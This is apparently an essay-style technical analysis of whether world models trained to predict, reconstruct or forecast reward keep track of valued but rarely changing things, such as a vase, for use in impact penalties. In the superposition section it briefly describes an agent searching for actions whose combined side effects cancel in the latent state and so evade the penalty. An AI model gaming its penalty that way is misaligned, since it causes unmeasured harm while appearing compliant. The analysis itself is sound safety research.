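A world model trains to predict, and a variable can vary a great deal without helping to predict anything. The information bottleneck method deals with this case. From the past $X$ it builds a summary $T$ that carries as much information as possible about the future $Y$ for the space it takes, by minimising

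$$I(X;T) - \beta \, I(Y;T).$$

Here $\beta$ sets how much a bit of foresight is worth relative to a bit of storage. For Gaussian variables the solution again has a cut-off, which *On Predictive Information in RNNs* (2019) writes out. In terms of $\rho_i^2$, the fraction of the variance in direction $i$ that the future accounts for, the summary includes that direction only if

$$\beta \rho_i^2 > 1.$$

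With $\beta = 10$, the summary drops any direction that shares less than a tenth of its variance with the future. *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020) explains that the summary gains dimensions in jumps as $\beta$ rises, with each jump at a critical value of $\beta$.

This objective is better at preserving the vase's state. Static on a television screen has a large variance but predicts nothing, so it is among the first things to be dropped. A vase takes up few pixels, but it stays whole or broken for years, so its current state predicts its later state almost perfectly, and the size of a variable makes no difference under this objective. A variable's contribution to the loss depends instead on how uncertain it is. If a vase is broken in one moment out of a thousand, its condition carries only about 0.011 bits of information. Storing it takes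 no more than that, so an ideal compressor would still keep it. But a model that never learned to track the vase would lose at most 0.011 bits of predictive information per moment, and a real training process may not pick up so small a gain.

The second premise therefore holds in both settings, but "contributes least" means low variance under squared error and little shared information with the future under an information objective. One objective can preserve a valued variable that the other drops.

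### Looking again instead of remembering

The first premise is hard to deny. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained language models on random data, which no model can compress, and found that the models stopped memorizing it at about 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate, a model with 8 billion parameters could store 3.6 gigabytes, or about 19 seconds of uncompressed high-definition video at 30 frames a second. Real video, however, has a lot of structure that a model can use to compress it, and a model doesn't need to store every frame.

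An agent doesn't have to store everything about the world in its model. A robot that has forgotten what is in a drawer can open the drawer. It can also keep a log of images, a map of the house or an inventory, and Kim describes world models with memories of this kind, including stores from which the model retrieves what it needs. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) cites earlier research that found retrieval also helps language models with less popular facts that they fail to recall on their own. The world's size relative to the model would then matter much less than the first premise suggests.

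The sceptic can reply that looking again helps only if something prompts the robot to look and the encoder preserves the relevant detail. The robot decides whether to open the drawer based on its current latent state. If nothing in that state suggests that the drawer might hold something of value, looking takes time and has no expected benefit. When the robot does look, the new image passes through the same encoder. An encoder that maps an intact vase and a cracked one to the same latent state will do so however often the robot checks.

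A log of raw images avoids the second problem, since another system or a person could interpret it differently. That makes records useful for finding damage afterwards. To prevent damage, something would have to consult them before the robot acts and know what to look for. So the reply to the first premise works well against the limit on storage, but prevention then depends on the encoder and on the decision about when to look, both of which training shaped.

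### Differences that matter to the future

The best theoretical answer to the second premise comes from computational mechanics, which studies how much of its past a process needs to remember in order to produce its future. The central idea is that of a sufficient statistic: a summary is sufficient for predicting something if the full data would add nothing to the prediction. Shalizi and Crutchfield (1999), in *Computational Mechanics*, construct such a summary for the whole future of a process. They put two histories $h$ and $h'$ into the same causal state exactly when both give the same probabilities for every possible future:

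$$h \sim h' \iff P(\text{future} \mid h) = P(\text{future} \mid h').$$

A sequence that repeats 0011 forever has four causal states, one for each position in the cycle, because the current position is all that matters about its past. Storing the current state takes 2 bits.

Shalizi and Crutchfield prove that causal states predict as well as the complete history does and that no equally good set of states is simpler. Causal states record "every difference (about the past) that makes a difference (to the future)". They also prove that any other set of states that predicts equally well may divide the causal states more finely but never merges two of them, except for histories that have zero probability. So a perfect predictor of any design has to keep every variable that ever affects an observation, however small the variable. For example, it has to keep track of whether a vase in a closed cupboard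 is broken, because someone will eventually open the cupboard.

This guarantee answers the second premise for a perfect predictor, but only one that predicts futures of every length. Shalizi and Crutchfield point out that if two histories lead to the same forecasts for the next $L$ steps and differ only after that, a model that merges them predicts those $L$ steps just as well and is simpler. A robot trained to predict the next minute therefore gains no accuracy by distinguishing a broken vase from an intact one in a cupboard that stays shut all week.

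Limited capacity also removes the guarantee. *Optimal Causal Inference* (Still, Crutchfield and Ellison, 2007) combines causal states with rate-distortion theory and shows that the exact causal states emerge as the penalty on storage goes to zero. With a positive penalty, the best model is an approximation that tends to group histories whose futures are nearly alike. Two versions of a house that differ only in one vase have very similar futures, so the model would tend to group them. The paper also notes that rate-distortion theory has no universal measure of error. The choice of measure determines what counts as relevant, and for a time series the paper chooses the future as a whole, which gives the vase no special weight.

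The exception for histories of zero probability matters because an agent can produce situations that never occurred in its training data. A model trained only on recordings in which nobody used a vase as a doorstop can predict anything about the result without increasing its training loss. Kim makes the broader point that predicting recorded data does not determine what would happen under different actions, unless the model also has data on interventions or assumptions about causes.

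Finally, people may value something that never affects an observation. Kim notes that two situations can lead to identical forecasts of every observation but differ in reward, so the information needed to predict well may not be enough to choose well. For instance, a house with the heirloom and a house with a perfect copy are in the same causal state.

### People act on what they value

Valued things shape human behaviour more than the third premise assumes. People dust a treasured vase, steer children away from it, insure it, and complain when someone moves it. A model that has to predict what people do or write will do better if it represents the things they care about, even when those things are small and rarely change. On this view, caring about something makes it useful for prediction, so the premise can apply only to things that nobody acts on. The argument is especially strong for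 language models, because so much of what people write is about what they value.

That reasoning works best for types of things, rather than individual things. Countless texts explain why families keep heirlooms, but nobody has written about the brooch in this particular drawer. Li measured a comparable divide in language models. A few things are mentioned constantly on the web and most hardly ever, and Li argues that each model has a frequency below which it does not store facts. A brooch that is never mentioned would fall below it. Researchers whose work has broad impact appear reliably in the models' answers. But even a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, which has a good concept of a computer scientist, cannot reliably name both the field of one with 10 to 50 citations and a genuine paper, system, affiliation or co-author of theirs.

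A household robot lives with the brooch's owner, which gives it a source of information about the brooch that a language model lacks. If she takes the brooch out every Sunday, the robot must keep track of it to predict her Sundays, but if she looks at it only twice a year, it adds almost nothing to the forecast of an ordinary day. Her strongest reaction would come when she found it gone, which is too late to protect it. The robot could instead infer from general knowledge that a brooch in a drawer may be precious. This sensible inference is probably the best support for this reply, but the robot can make it only if the encoder has registered the brooch.

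People also value some things so much that they keep them from changing. The air in a house almost always contains enough oxygen, and nobody talks about it. In recordings of ordinary life, the oxygen level has close to zero variance, so the formula above gives it zero bits. A model trained on those recordings would gain little from representing oxygen until an agent did something that used it up. Text about fires and mines would help, since it describes what happens when the air goes bad, but that is again knowledge of the type, and the robot would still need a reading of the air in this house.

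The third premise therefore holds for only some variables. It is least convincing for things people handle and discuss every day, and most convincing for particular objects they rarely touch and conditions they take for granted.

### A strong claim and a weak one

People who make this argument may mean the strong claim that every finite compression loses something people value, or the weak claim that nothing in a predictive training objective prevents such a loss.

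The strong claim requires the information that people value to exceed the model's capacity, and there is little reason to think it does. The first premise covers only the total information in the world. Suppose people could rank every state of a house on a scale with 1,000 levels. An encoder that recorded only the level would need 10 bits and would never merge two states that people value differently. It would be useless for a task such as folding laundry, but it would meet Krakovna's proposed condition for a good representation. Even recording whether each of 10,000 objects in the house is intact would take only 10,000 bits, or 1,250 bytes.

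The strong claim would be true if human values made infinitely fine distinctions, because any finite code would then blur some of them. But a larger code could make the blur as small as anyone liked, and an impact penalty can tolerate an error that nobody would notice. To matter in practice, the argument would have to show that the distinctions people value are too numerous for any model they could build. Remmelt's argument comes closest, but it includes all physical interactions, the vast majority of which nobody cares about.

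The 10-bit encoder is possible as far as capacity goes, but nobody can write down the ranking, and a predictive objective does not contain it. The weak claim requires only this, plus one case in which keeping a valued variable and losing it score equally under the objective. The sequence 0011 is such a case. Suppose a model has one bit instead of the two it needs, and its objective is to keep as much information as possible about the next two symbols. Those symbols can be 00, 01, 11 or 10, so the model has to sort four possibilities into two groups. Grouping 00 with 01 and 11 with 10 preserves the next symbol but not the one after. Grouping 00 with 11 and 01 with 10 preserves whether the two symbols are alike, but no information about the next symbol on its own. Both groupings preserve exactly one bit, so they score equally, even though only the first is any use to someone who cares about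 the next symbol.

Refuting the weak claim would require a guarantee that holds under limited capacity, over the model's training horizon, and in situations the agent creates. The causal-state theorem does not provide one. But sceptics sometimes infer too much from the weak claim. A trained encoder is not likely to drop something that matters merely because the objective allows it, and the four premises include no estimate of how often this happens.

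## Which variables each training objective keeps

How often training drops something people value depends on what the model trains to do, because each objective makes different variables cheap to lose. Most world models use one of three objectives, or a mix of them:

- Reconstruction: a decoder turns the latent state back into an image, and the loss is the squared difference from the real image, $\|\mathrm{dec}(z_t) - x_t\|^2$.
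- Latent prediction: a joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, has no decoder and predicts only the next latent state. Its loss is $\|\mathrm{pred}(z_t,a_t) - z_{t+1}\|^2 + \eta\,C$. The term $C$, with weight $\eta$, penalises collapse, since an encoder that mapped every image to the same point would make prediction trivially perfect.
- Reward prediction: the model predicts the task reward from the latent state, with loss $(\hat r(z_t) - r_t)^2$.

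### Reconstruction and vanishing objects

Suppose an image has 64 × 64 pixels with brightness between 0 and 1, and a ball covers 9 of them and differs from the background by 0.5. A decoder that leaves out the ball adds 9 × 0.5² = 2.25 to the squared error. An error of 0.025 on each of the other 4,087 pixels, which a person would barely see, adds 2.55. Correcting the background's shade therefore reduces the squared error more than representing the ball does.

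Okada and Taniguchi (2020), in *Dreaming*, called this object vanishing. They took an early version of Dreamer, which learned by reconstruction, and replaced its decoder with a contrastive objective, which trains the model to match each latent state to its own image among a batch of others. In a task where a simulated arm must reach a small target, Dreamer scored 8 out of a possible 1,000 and the new version scored 868. With a larger target, both scored above 900. In a task that involves swinging up a pendulum with a thin pole, Dreamer scored 432 and the new version scored 811.

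However, removing the decoder was not enough by itself. Without random cropping of the training images, the contrastive model scored 11 on the small target. In running tasks, the contrastive model also lost the chequered floor pattern, which Dreamer kept. The camera follows the robot in these tasks, so only the floor moving past shows how fast the robot is going. The contrastive model scored 566 on one of them, compared with Dreamer's 781.

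Whether a model trained to reconstruct images keeps track of a small object depends on what else it has to reconstruct. In *MuDreamer*, Burchi and Timofte (2024) tested one such model, DreamerV3, on catching a ball in a cup. It scored 957 against a plain background. When they replaced the background with videos of cars driving, it scored 28, about the same as acting at random, although the ball was no smaller. Their own model, which learns by predicting rewards and actions instead of reconstructing pixels, scored 931 against the plain background and 905 against the videos.

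*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) describes Dreamer 4, whose encoder still learns by reconstruction. It rebuilds video frames with up to 90% of their patches hidden. The loss combines squared error with a perceptual term, which compares the features a vision network finds in the images. The model predicts object interactions in the game Minecraft far better than its predecessors did. But the encoder is frozen before the model learns to predict, so learning to predict can't restore information the encoder has already dropped.

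Objects still disappear from the forecasts of some recent models. *Frozen Flows Forget* (2026) describes a robot model that was retrained purely in latent space, without a pixel loss. Its forecasts then omitted an object while the gripper carried it and showed it again only once it was in the basket.

Several remedies keep the decoder but limit what it has to reconstruct. *Make the Pertinent Salient* (Kim, Lanier et al., 2024) reconstructs only the parts of the image that designers have marked as relevant to the task. *StarWM* (Zhang, Wurzberger et al., 2026) has the model find those parts itself, by looking for regions that change with the agent's actions or are predictable over time. Everything else goes into a separate stream, which the model discards when it forecasts. *TaskSense* (2026) similarly combines selective reconstruction with a loss for recovering the agent's actions. These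 methods keep the ball because the task or the agent's actions involve it, but a vase that nobody has marked, moved or rewarded resembles the clutter they are designed to remove.

### Reward prediction

A model that learned only from rewards would be the worst of the three for an impact penalty, because the task reward is usually the same whether or not a side effect happens.

A related method, bisimulation, makes the problem exact. It trains the encoder so that the distance between two states reflects how different their rewards are now and later. When transitions are deterministic, the target distance is

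$$d(s_1,s_2) = |r_1 - r_2| + \gamma\, d(s_1',s_2'),$$

where $s_1'$ and $s_2'$ are the next states and the discount $\gamma$ is below 1. Let $D$ be the largest distance between any two states that differ only in whether the vase is intact. If neither the reward nor anything else in the house depends on the vase, the first term is zero and the next states again differ at most in the vase. So $D \le \gamma D$, which is possible only if $D = 0$. The ideal encoder merges the two states completely, and no penalty weight can separate them again. Training on the penalised reward would not help either, because the agent computes the penalty from the same latent state.

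*JEPA-Bisim* (Toso, Shadunts and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of bisimulation without the reward term to make a JEPA model ignore changing backgrounds. The resulting model did so with latent states up to ten times smaller than the original model's. Removing the reward term does not make a model keep the vase's state, because that term was already zero in the vase example.

Reward provides little information for learning, and models rarely rely on it alone. MuDreamer also predicts the agent's actions and its expected future reward. Without those two additions, its average score over 20 tasks fell from 785 to 505. Such additions may preserve some unrewarded variables, but only those that help predict actions or future rewards.

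### What latent prediction keeps

JEPA models can match models trained with reconstruction on some tasks. *Dreamer-CDP* (Hauri and Zenke, 2026) did so in Crafter, a survival game where earlier models without reconstruction had done worse. The latent state can leave out texture because no decoder has to reproduce it, but *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) warns that latent distance can then miss details the task needs.

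According to the best-known account, these models favor slow features. A background that stays the same throughout a recording is easy to predict. If it also differs between recordings, encoding it spreads out the latent states, which avoids the penalty on collapse. The model can therefore satisfy both parts of the loss by encoding the background, without learning how anything moves.

Karmann, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *MotionJEPA*, using a version of Pong with a fast ball, two bats that the agent controls, and a score that changes slowly. They trained LeWorldModel, a recent JEPA world model, and used probes to measure how well each feature could be recovered. An error of 0 means perfect recovery, and an error of 1 is no better than always guessing the average.

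| Encoder | Ball | Bats | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, random weights | 0.143 | 0.093 | 0.115 |
| LeWorldModel, default settings | 0.999 | 1.002 | 0.003 |
| LeWorldModel, tuned settings | 0.163 | 0.018 | 0.012 |
| Trained to recover the agent's actions | 1.001 | 0.002 | 1.002 |
| MotionJEPA | 0.005 | 0.003 | 0.004 |

With default settings, the model kept the score in Pong but lost the positions of the ball and bats. Its latent state had 192 dimensions, more than enough for the game's six position and score variables. An untrained encoder did much better on the ball and bats, so training had removed information that random weights kept. This did not show up in the training loss. Tuning fixed most of the problem in Pong but helped much less in two more complex games.

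MotionJEPA, the paper's own model, is also trained to predict a summary of the difference between consecutive frames. It recovered every feature in all three games with an error below 0.1. This is promising for capturing side effects, because a breaking vase changes the picture regardless of who breaks it or whether anyone is rewarded. The recordings would still need to contain breakages.

A second account is that JEPA models drop whatever they cannot predict. In *Predictive Objectives Discard Exogenous Control-Relevant Features*, Pendharkar (2026) put a small patch in the corner of tiny images, over a moving but fully predictable background. The patch was light or dark at random at each step, and the agent earned a reward only if its action matched the patch. A probe could tell light from dark 51% of the time using the JEPA model's latent state, barely better than guessing, and 100% of the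 time using that of a model trained by reconstruction. Enlarging the JEPA model's latent state from 16 to 1,024 dimensions raised the probe's accuracy to only 56%.

Pendharkar also varied whether the agent's actions could change the patch and whether the reward depended on it. These are the resulting probe accuracies, where 0.50 is chance:

| Objective | Agent changes it, rewarded | Agent changes it, unrewarded | Agent can't change it, rewarded | Agent can't change it, unrewarded |
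|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| JEPA without actions | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| JEPA given the action | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| JEPA with reward prediction | 1.00 | 0.51 | 1.00 | 0.52 |

Pendharkar recommends adding reward prediction, and labelling 5% of the steps with rewards was enough to recover the rewarded patch fully. For an impact penalty, however, the important result is the one for a patch that the agent changes and nobody rewards, since such a change is a side effect. Adding reward prediction does no better than plain JEPA on that patch, and only reconstruction kept it. The patch covered 9 of 144 pixels, a much larger share of the image than the ball in the earlier example.

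### Velocity and single frames

Some variables are missing because of what the model has to predict, however large it is. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Frozen in a Frame*, point out that most JEPA world models predict the latent state of a single frame. Write $q_t$ for the positions of everything in view. A sharp image depends only on positions, so $x_t = g(q_t)$, and the latent state is

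$$z_t = \mathrm{enc}(g(q_t)).$$

Two scenes with the same positions but opposite velocities therefore have the same latent state, no matter which encoder is used. In the released LeWorldModel checkpoints, linear probes recovered position with an $R^2$ of 0.94 to 0.98 but recovered velocity no better than chance.

This matters for a penalty that compares single-frame latent states. A vase standing at the edge of a table and a vase sliding off it can look identical at one instant, so they would receive the same penalty until the sliding one had visibly moved. This argument does not account for motion blur, which would give some indication of speed in a real camera. Models with a running memory, such as Dreamer, also avoid the problem because their latent state depends on earlier frames too.

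This gap is easy to fix once someone has noticed it. Zhang and colleagues added a part to the latent state that encodes the differences between consecutive frames, and trained the model to predict it. When the task was to stop at a goal, the final distance from the goal was 55% smaller for a simulated pendulum and 64% smaller for a pole balanced on a cart than with a model that lacked this part.

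### Predictive closure

*Predictive Closure* (Levy, Lidayan and Goldberg, 2026) argues that a JEPA model selects sets of features, whereas slowness and unpredictability are properties of individual features. For example, a traffic light may be impossible to predict, but its current colour helps predict whether a waiting cyclist will ride off next.

Their argument begins with the penalty on collapse, which pushes the latent states towards a fixed distribution $P$. If every encoder matches that distribution, every latent state has the same entropy $H(P)$, and an encoder can improve only by lowering its prediction error. Suppose the errors are Gaussian with variance $\sigma$ in each of the $k$ latent dimensions. Then, up to a constant for rounding,

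$$I(z_t; z_{t+1}) = H(P) - \tfrac{k}{2}\log(2\pi e\,\sigma).$$

A smaller error thus means that the present latent state carries more information about the next one. (Without the Gaussian assumption, reducing the error raises a lower bound on that information.) Now let $Y_t(S)$ be the values at time $t$ of a set of features $S$. The latent state and the full set of features that can be read from it determine each other, so ideal training selects

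$$S^* = \arg\max_{S} I\big(Y_t(S);\, Y_{t+1}(S)\big)$$

among the sets that exactly fill the latent state's entropy. Levy and colleagues call the winning set the predictive closure. Since all these sets have the same entropy, it is also the set for which two costs have the smallest sum. Write $x$ for the current image, and $Y$ and $Y'$ for the set's present and next values. One cost is $H(Y' \mid x)$, the uncertainty about the next values that would remain even if the model used the whole image. The other, which they call predictive leakage, is $I(x; Y' \mid Y)$, or what the image reveals about the next values but the set itself does not.

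To see how this works, take a street scene with three features of one bit each and a latent state that holds two bits. The traffic light is red or green at random at each step. The cyclist rides at the next step exactly if the light is green now. A shop sign is on or off and stays as it is 90% of the time. The possible pairs compare as follows, in bits:

| Pair kept | Uncertainty | Leakage | Sum |
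|---|---|---|---|
| Light and cyclist | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Light and sign | 1.47 | 0 | 1.47 |
| Cyclist and sign | 0.47 | 1 | 1.47 |

The best pair to keep is the light and the cyclist, although the sign is the only one of the three variables whose present value helps predict its own future. Keeping the light adds one bit of uncertainty, but it removes the bit of leakage that the cyclist would otherwise cause.

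If a second, independent shop sign is added, the two signs have a sum of 0.94. This is lower than 1, so they displace both the light and the cyclist, even though neither the light nor the cyclist has changed.

The same reasoning applies to the earlier results. The score in Pong rarely changes within one time step, so it adds almost nothing to the sum, while the ball adds more. Pendharkar's patch adds one bit of uncertainty and does not help predict anything else in the image. The patch's value determined the reward, but the plain JEPA model did not have to predict rewards.

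### Testing the theory with collages

Levy and colleagues trained small JEPA models on collages of photographs, with only three latent dimensions so that features had to compete. In the first experiment, each frame showed two photographs and a light that changed colour at random. One photograph was replaced at each step, and the experimenters varied how often the light determined which one. The more often the light determined this, the better a probe could recover its colour, even though its next colour was always unpredictable.

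The second experiment used two pairs of photographs, A and B, and C and D. Within each pair, a photograph could be copied into the other's place in the next frame. The average chance of copying stayed at 80% for A and B, while the researchers raised it from 75% to 95% for C and D. In all three training runs, the model went from representing A and B better to representing C and D better. Neither pair helped to predict the other, so this reversal came purely from competition between them.

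In the third experiment, A and B competed with a larger cycle of photographs whose links were stronger (93%, compared with 85% for A and B). As the cycle grew from 2 photographs to 16, probes recovered its members less accurately, and at 16 the model represented A and B better than the cycle. According to the theory, a latent state with room for only part of the cycle loses the links to the missing members. This is the weakest of the three results, because A and B overtook the cycle in only one of three runs when the collapse penalty had less weight, and because the size of the photographs changed along with their number.

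They also tried to change which variables the model kept, using one training run per setting. When the model had to reconstruct a coarse version of C from its latent state, it also learned to represent D almost as well, although D was never a target. It represented A and B less well. An auxiliary loss can therefore protect a variable indirectly, by targeting a related variable that is easier to specify.

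These results all come from artificial scenes, and they confirm the direction of the effects more than their size. But the theory predicted several of the effects in advance, including some on features that nobody had altered. Accounts based on single features do not explain the effects on unaltered features.

### What this means for a vase

If the theory is right, a model is most likely to leave out a valued thing when nothing else in the model depends on it. For example, a caged hamster moves unpredictably, and its movements do little to help predict the rest of the house, so a JEPA model does better on its training objective by leaving the hamster out.

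A vase on a shelf is less obviously at risk of being left out of the latent state, because it almost never changes and keeping it therefore adds almost no prediction error. But the same is true of the grain of the wood and the pattern on the wallpaper. Levy and colleagues cite an experiment in which a small fixed pattern, added to the images, took over most of the latent state. The objective gives no reason to keep the vase rather than the many other unchanging details that nobody values.

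By contrast, an open front door helps predict where the dog will go, and a running tap helps predict whether the sink will overflow. A model that represents the dog or the sink therefore benefits from representing the door or the tap, even if nobody rewards it for doing so. That benefit disappears if the model doesn't represent the dog or the sink.

Whether a training objective keeps a variable also depends on the time step. A partner that reacts only on Sunday does not help keep the variable in a model that predicts a fraction of a second ahead. A longer step or a multi-step loss would help.

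Adding sensors to cover unforeseen hazards can cause a model of this kind to lose other information. Levy and colleagues note that if the latent state stays the same size, readings from an independent and highly predictable process could displace features of the original images. A designer who adds a thermometer to protect the wax on a hotplate should therefore check whether the model has stopped representing other features.

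### Does giving the model the action help?

Levy and colleagues suggest that a JEPA model that receives the agent's action will favour features the agent affects, because the action helps to predict them. This would be the right bias for an impact penalty whose baseline is doing nothing. Anything the agent can't affect is the same whether or not the agent acts, so the model could leave it out without changing the penalty, as long as it doesn't alter what the action would do.

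The experiment used only a stand-in for an action, a separate copy of photograph C given to the predictor. With this input, the model represented D better when C was copied to D at least 75% of the time, but worse when it was copied 60% of the time. The model also represented A better and B worse, which the theory does not explain.

Two of the experiments above come closer to testing the suggestion with real actions, and neither supports its simple form. Pendharkar's JEPA model received the action, but only 51% of the time did a probe recover the patch that the action controlled. LeWorldModel also receives the action, but with default settings it lost the bats, the only objects in Pong that the agent directly controls.

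The theory suggests a likely reason. Without the action, the patch's next value is uncertain, so the objective penalizes keeping it. Knowing the action removes that penalty, but a predictable background has no penalty either, so the patch gains no advantage over it. On this reading, action conditioning should help most in scenes where little else is predictable, unlike a quiet living room.

Requiring the model to recover the action from two consecutive latent states has a stronger effect. In Pong, this kept the bats almost perfectly but lost the ball and the score. In Pendharkar's images, it kept a patch that the agent changed, even when no reward depended on the patch, though the agent mostly took rewarded actions rather than random ones.

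Even so, that objective keeps only some of the variables a penalty needs. A model can usually infer a household robot's action from how its arm moved, without representing the vase that the arm knocked over. The maze model that ignored the block was trained on a loss of this kind. Karmann and colleagues add that the method may work poorly when an action has a delayed effect, as when a robot leaves a tap running and the floor floods an hour later. A penalty based on this objective could therefore respond strongly to the robot's movements but hardly at all to the damage they cause.

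## Whether larger models recover what smaller ones drop

An obvious reply to these results is that the models were small, and that larger ones will represent what they missed. This reply combines three claims that need separate evidence:

- Capacity: a larger model has room for variables that a smaller one drops, just as the last variable in the four-variable example gets its share once the budget exceeds 6 bits.
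- Data: a larger training set contains more examples of rare things, so the model has enough of them to learn from.
- Breadth: a model trained for many tasks needs more variables, so fewer of them are useless to it.

### Skills in order of use

As language models grow, their average error falls smoothly, following a power law. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, explain the smooth curve as the sum of many sudden gains. They suppose that models learn in separate pieces, called quanta, each of which a model either has or lacks. A quantum might be a fact or the skill of continuing a number sequence. On this account, models learn the most useful quanta first, and a larger model gets further down the same list.

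If every piece helps equally whenever it applies, the order depends only on how often each one applies. The paper assumes that the $k$-th most common piece applies to a fraction

$$p_k \propto k^{-(1+\alpha)}$$

of the training examples. A model that has learned the first $n$ pieces still makes avoidable errors on the rest. Adding up the frequencies of the missing pieces gives an avoidable loss proportional to $n^{-\alpha}$, which is the observed power law.

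Two more assumptions relate the list to model size and training data. The first is that each piece takes up the same number of parameters, $C$, so a model with $N$ parameters has room for $N/C$ pieces. The second is that a model needs about $\tau$ examples of a piece to learn it, so $D$ training examples are enough to learn pieces with a frequency of at least $\tau/D$.

Michaud and colleagues tested this on 500 small puzzles, each with its own rule for combining three bits. The frequencies of the puzzles followed a power law, and networks generally learned the more common puzzles first. Performance on any one puzzle jumped once the network or the dataset was large enough, while the average error fell smoothly.

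### What each tenfold drop in frequency costs

By the formula, a piece with frequency $f$ has a rank proportional to $f^{-1/(1+\alpha)}$. To learn pieces that are ten times rarer, a model therefore needs ten times the data and $10^{1/(1+\alpha)}$ times the parameters. Michaud and colleagues measured $\alpha$ at about 0.083 for six Pythia language models, which works out to about 8.4 times the parameters.

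Take a model that is just able to learn skills that help on one token in a million. (A token is a word or part of a word.) Under these assumptions, rarer skills cost the following multiples of what that model needed:

| Frequency of the skill | Data | Parameters | Avoidable loss left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 1 in 10 million | 10 | 8.4 | 84% |
| 1 in 100 million | 100 | 70 | 70% |
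| 1 in 1 billion | 1,000 | 589 | 59% |

In this model, larger networks keep learning new skills, but rarer skills take much more compute. Training compute grows roughly with data times parameters, so learning skills that are ten times rarer takes about 84 times as much. Each such step lowers the loss by only 16%, and that reduction is spread over all the new skills, so the loss curve hardly reflects whether the network has learned any particular one.

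Collecting enough data may be feasible for general kinds of accidents. Suppose a robot's model needs 100 recordings of a vase breaking, and one in every thousand hours of household video contains one. The model would then need 100,000 hours of video, which 10,000 robots recording for ten hours a day would collect in a day. For an accident ten times rarer, they would need ten days.

Adding more homes to the dataset doesn't help in the same way with a particular brooch, because the brooch appears in recordings from only one house and each added house makes its share of the data smaller. The skill of tracking small objects in drawers can transfer, but the robot can apply it to the brooch only if its sensors detect the brooch. Size alone may not supply facts about individual things, as little-cited work in computer science has shown.

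### How the quantization account has fared

The evidence from real language models was always weaker than the evidence from puzzles. Michaud and colleagues grouped 10,000 of a small model's predictions by how similarly training on them would change its parameters, as a rough guide to which skill each one used. On a logarithmic plot, the group sizes fell with a slope of −1.24. Their theory predicted −1.08, and they put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more. Performance on most tokens also improved at several model sizes rather than at one. This fits the theory if most tokens draw on several skills, but the researchers say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a model learns is discrete.

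*AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) found a similar pattern in game-playing agents. When AlphaZero agents play Connect Four and Pentago, the frequency of board positions follows a power law. This gives some reason to think that rarity limits agents as it limits language models.

Later work has mostly kept the idea of separate skills but questioned what determines the order in which they are learned and how long each takes. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) proposes a "domino" model, in which a network learns skills one after another and each takes about as long as the last. In this model, reaching skills ten times rarer would take about 8.4 times as many training steps, instead of 10, which the paper reports is closer to published scaling results. However, both models predict that larger networks would not improve at all if a skill's frequency were exactly inversely proportional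 to its rank, which observations contradict.

Frequency also turns out to be only half of the story. Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, derive the time needed to learn a skill $q$ as

$$T_q \propto \frac{\kappa_q}{p_q},$$

where $p_q$ is how often examples require the skill and $\kappa_q$ is how hard it is to learn given what the network can already do. A network that has learned to square numbers, for instance, can get to $x^8$ by squaring three times, which is easier than learning it from nothing. In 64 puzzles of equal difficulty, more frequent ones came earlier, with a rank correlation of −0.80. When puzzles built on one another, the order could change with how often each kind appeared in training.

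This helps the argument from scale. A model that already tracks cups and bowls has less to learn about vases, so it may learn about them even if they appear less often than the table suggests they must. Michaud and colleagues also acknowledge that their formulas don't account for larger networks learning more from the same data. But Minniti and colleagues tested their theory only on puzzles and on converting digits into English number names, and they don't know how far it extends to skills that develop gradually.

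A model may also represent a variable before its scores improve. *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025) describes networks that gradually learned internal features while their performance stayed poor, then suddenly mastered the task. A flat score is therefore weak evidence that a variable is missing, and a probe is a better test.

### Features that share dimensions

The quantization model gives every piece of knowledge its own storage. Networks can do better than this through superposition, which means representing more features than they have dimensions. Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic studied it in small networks in 2022. If feature $i$ has value $f_i$ and direction $w_i$, the hidden vector is

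$$h = \sum_i f_i\, w_i.$$

When a model represents more features than it has dimensions, the features' directions have to overlap, so reading one feature also picks up some of the others. This does little harm when features are sparse, meaning that each one is usually zero.

The smallest case has two features that are never negative and one dimension to hold them. Give them opposite directions, so that $h = f_1 - f_2$, and decode them as

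$$\hat f_1 = \max(0,h), \qquad \hat f_2 = \max(0,-h).$$

The decoder recovers both values exactly unless the two features are active together. If each is active 1% of the time, independently of the other, that happens once in 10,000 moments. The decoder needs its non-linear step to do this. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), explains that every linear decoder in such a case leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained.

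This code also gives $h = 0$ when both features equal 1, just as when neither is active. Suppose that $f_1$ is a broken vase and $f_2$ is a running tap. A robot that broke the vase and left the tap running would return the latent state to its starting value, so no penalty computed from that state could rise. Training data may hardly ever contain this combination, but an agent that searches for actions with a low penalty could reach such combinations far more often than they would occur by chance.

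Superposition makes the cut-off between kept and dropped features less sharp but doesn't remove it. In the networks that Elhage and colleagues trained, some features got their own dimension, others shared one, and the rest were dropped. The outcome depended on how sparse and how important the features were, because dropping a feature increases the loss, but so does the interference from keeping it.

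### Blurred or missing

Whether rare features are blurred or missing matters a great deal for the argument from scale. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) switched small networks between the two outcomes by changing weight decay, a common training setting that shrinks a network's weights. With strong decay, the networks represented only the most frequent features, about as many as they had dimensions. With weight growth in place of decay, they represented nearly all the features, with some overlap. Features could therefore be missing from a network even when it had enough room to represent them in blurred form.

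In the blurred regime, the loss was inversely proportional to the width $m$ for a wide range of frequency distributions. A network could represent about $m^2/2$ features with small overlaps, so doubling the width would quadruple that number. The loss did not follow this inverse relationship when the frequencies were very uneven, because the rarest features still had large overlaps and accounted for most of the loss.

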